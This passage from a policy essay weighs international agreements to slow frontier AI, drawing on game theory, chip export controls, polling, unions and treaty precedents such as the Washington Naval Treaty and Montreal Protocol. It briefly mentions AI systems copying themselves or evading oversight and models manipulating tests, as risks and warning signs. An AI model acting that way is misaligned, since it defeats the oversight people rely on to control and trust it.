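Companies and lawmakers also disagree about what the companies promised. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The two sides will find it much harder to agree on whether a company is developing AI too quickly than on whether it published a document too late.

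Amodei thinks companies can also push one another towards caution. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising access for outside evaluators. But giving access is a much smaller concession than delaying a model, and nobody has yet shown that companies would give up months of progress to compete for recruits.

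### Reasons it could hold

Few countries and companies would have to agree, because the United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI development. Dasdan cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that, in many situations like this, the temptation to defect grows with the number of players, since each one bears a smaller share of the harm. Dasdan also cites Elinor Ostrom's research, which found that communities succeed more often in managing shared resources such as fisheries when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another, and penalties increase with repeated offences. An agreement on frontier models would involve a small group but, for now, little monitoring and no penalties.

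Members could withhold advanced chips from a country that left the agreement. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The departing country would keep the chips it had but might struggle to replace them as they became outdated. This threat is more effective against smaller countries than against China, which is building its own supply chain partly because of existing export controls. It is also hard to imagine Taiwan or the Netherlands cutting off the United States, which helps defend them.

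Both leading powers also have reason to fear losing control of AI. Wagman argues that they don't need to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither benefits from a system that copies itself or evades oversight. Finke notes that leading AI figures from both countries have signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. But scientists don't decide whether to race, and the incident channel is only weak evidence that the two presidents share this fear, because early warning would justify a channel even if they thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

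Most Americans favour caution on AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a Future of Life Institute survey that autumn, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none at all. The Gallup result is more persuasive because the institute campaigns for such limits. Both surveys predate the events of September 2026, and neither included a question about whether people would accept slower growth or higher prices.

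Public attitudes to AI vary greatly between countries. A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Pew did not survey China, but in that year's Edelman Trust Barometer, 72% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. China's leaders therefore probably face less public pressure to slow AI down, and could more easily ignore any pressure they do face.

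Unions support limits on deployment much more than limits on development. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, campaigned for the Californian bills that would have required a person in self-driving trucks. Union members want to keep particular jobs and can easily notice when an employer breaks the rules. A cap on training runs offers them no immediate benefit. Unions in many countries would therefore defend an agreement that reserved positions for people, while one that capped compute would depend on governments and a few activists.

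### What earlier limits achieved

Rulers have often blocked labour-saving machines. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that they had good reasons, since workers who lost their livelihoods might revolt, while merchants and inventors received most of the gains. The ribbon loom, for example, let one person weave several ribbons at once. An imperial decree banned it throughout the German lands in 1685, the emperor renewed the ban in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765. The renewal suggests that some weavers were ignoring the ban, but it still discouraged open use of the loom for 80 years.

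Frey argues that this changed when rivalry between states made blocking technology more dangerous than allowing it. A government that kept out machines risked becoming poorer and weaker than its neighbours. In 1812, Britain made destroying certain textile machines a capital offence and sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites who were breaking them.

This history supports both sides, since it shows that governments can delay automation for generations when they want to but may turn against their own workers when they fear a foreign rival. An international agreement would have to reduce that fear, for example by giving each government evidence that the other was also holding back. Frey's account is mostly about deployment, so it is weaker evidence on whether governments could stop a rival from secretly inventing a better machine.

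The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which covered weapons rather than work, limited the total tonnage of battleships that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could have. Japan was allowed three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. It accepted the smaller fleet in return for a promise from those two countries not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The treaty's members scrapped ships and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years.

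The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is difficult to hide. The larger problem was that the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies began building more of them, much as AI companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning if an agreement limited only pretraining. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were also heavier than the treaty allowed. The members extended the limits to cruisers in 1930, but Japan no longer wanted the existing balance of power, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. The limits ended two years later, after restraining the most expensive ships for about 14 years.

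The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has lasted much longer, partly because members stopped buying the banned chemicals from non-members, so a country that refused to join could not take over the market. Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and from 1991 a fund helped pay for their new equipment. China and India joined after members agreed to create this fund. Every country in the United Nations is now a member, and none has left.

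Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years. A year later, another team traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Air sampling cannot detect a secret training run, so the protocol is a better model for rewards and penalties than for verification. Countries would also give up far more by limiting AI than they did by giving up these gases, because companies already had substitutes for many of their uses.

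### How the limits could loosen or end

A country is more likely to join an agreement if it knows how the limits could end. Finke surveyed eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies exactly what would cause the whole treaty to lapse. Most set out only how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke distinguishes leaving from a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits for everyone. If the agreement caps the compute used in training, meeting the condition raises the cap by a step. Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, in order of importance:

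1. **Accuracy.** The condition should be met only if the danger has really fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to meet it in other ways.
2. **Sovereignty.** Governments should be able to act on their own judgement if it changes.
3. **Verifiability.** Members should be able to agree on whether the condition has been met.
4. **Precedent.** Governments will have more confidence in a rule that has worked before.

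A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the limits to end could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models, and interested parties could lobby governments just before the decision.

A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but it might weigh risks differently from the governments. One might worry more about unemployment and another about losing control. Governments might therefore refuse to join if the council alone could keep the limits in place. Finke suggests a council could instead judge narrower questions chosen in advance, such as whether researchers can prove that an AI system meets a safety requirement.

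Finke recommends combining the two. The limits would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation set up at the start would then specify the conditions for loosening them. Governments would not have to agree now on how to recognise safe AI, which nobody yet knows how to do, and the organisation would have time to learn from research done during the slowdown. But governments would be agreeing to conditions they had not seen, which makes the right to withdraw more important.

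A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke imagines an outsider that was far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members that gave notice then would be free to respond by the time the outsider could start training. Four months is a short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

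| Treaty | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, and not before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months, with an explanation of extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and other countries disputed whether it was valid |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months, with a similar explanation | The United States gave notice in December 2001 |
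| Montreal Protocol | One year | No member has left |

A four-month notice period limits how much warning members get when one of them decides to race. A government could secretly prepare data centres and better training methods, give notice that it was leaving, and start training as soon as the four months were over. Longer notice would give the others more time to respond, but a member that felt threatened might then ignore the rule. Inspections would have to continue throughout the notice period, when members have most reason to distrust the country that is leaving.

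Wagman wants governments to agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research is done by AI alone or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. Development would continue until these signs appeared, and specified work would then slow or pause until safeguards caught up. This would be easier to sign than an immediate limit, because a leader who thinks the danger is low would expect the slowdown never to be triggered. But the same leader would have a strong reason to dispute the evidence when a warning sign appeared.

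Limits on deployment could have more specific conditions. For example, an agreement could let insurers automate refusals once blind tests showed that the system made fewer mistakes than officers, or lower an automation tax once most displaced workers had found comparable jobs. Negotiators could write these conditions now, since regulators already know how to measure errors and earnings. A rule meant to preserve people's political influence, of the kind Kulveit and colleagues propose, would need a different condition, because better decisions by machines would not restore that influence.

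### Keeping members in

Penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the low-risk example, a penalty of 6 would turn a country's gain of 5 from racing alone into a loss of 1. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching the country, the penalty would have to be 12 to have the same expected effect. Each country would also have to be at least 83% confident that the other would hold back, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty if both raced.

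Financial pressure can work without a treaty or a court. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks treat business with those countries as riskier. A 2021 study by economists at the International Monetary Fund found that being put on the "grey list" reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A similar list could discourage a small country from hosting forbidden data centres, but the United States and China are too important to the world economy for banks to avoid, and both can retaliate.

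Restricting trade access may be a better way to enforce limits on deployment. Members could agree to buy AI-intensive services only from countries that apply the same rules, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-depleting chemicals. An insurer could then no longer send its claims abroad to avoid a tax or a rule that reserves a decision for humans. Members would have to agree on which services count and buy enough of them for outsiders to care. The restriction could also conflict with world trade rules.

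Sharing the benefits of AI would give countries a reason to stay in the agreement that doesn't depend on detecting violations. In the low-risk example, paying a country 6 a year to hold back would have the same effect as the penalty, but the other members would have to fund it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers members access to AI infrastructure, which is probably cheaper for the leading countries than cash. But that access would also speed up automation in the countries that receive it. Medicines developed with AI, or money to retrain workers, would reward members without undermining the limits on deployment.
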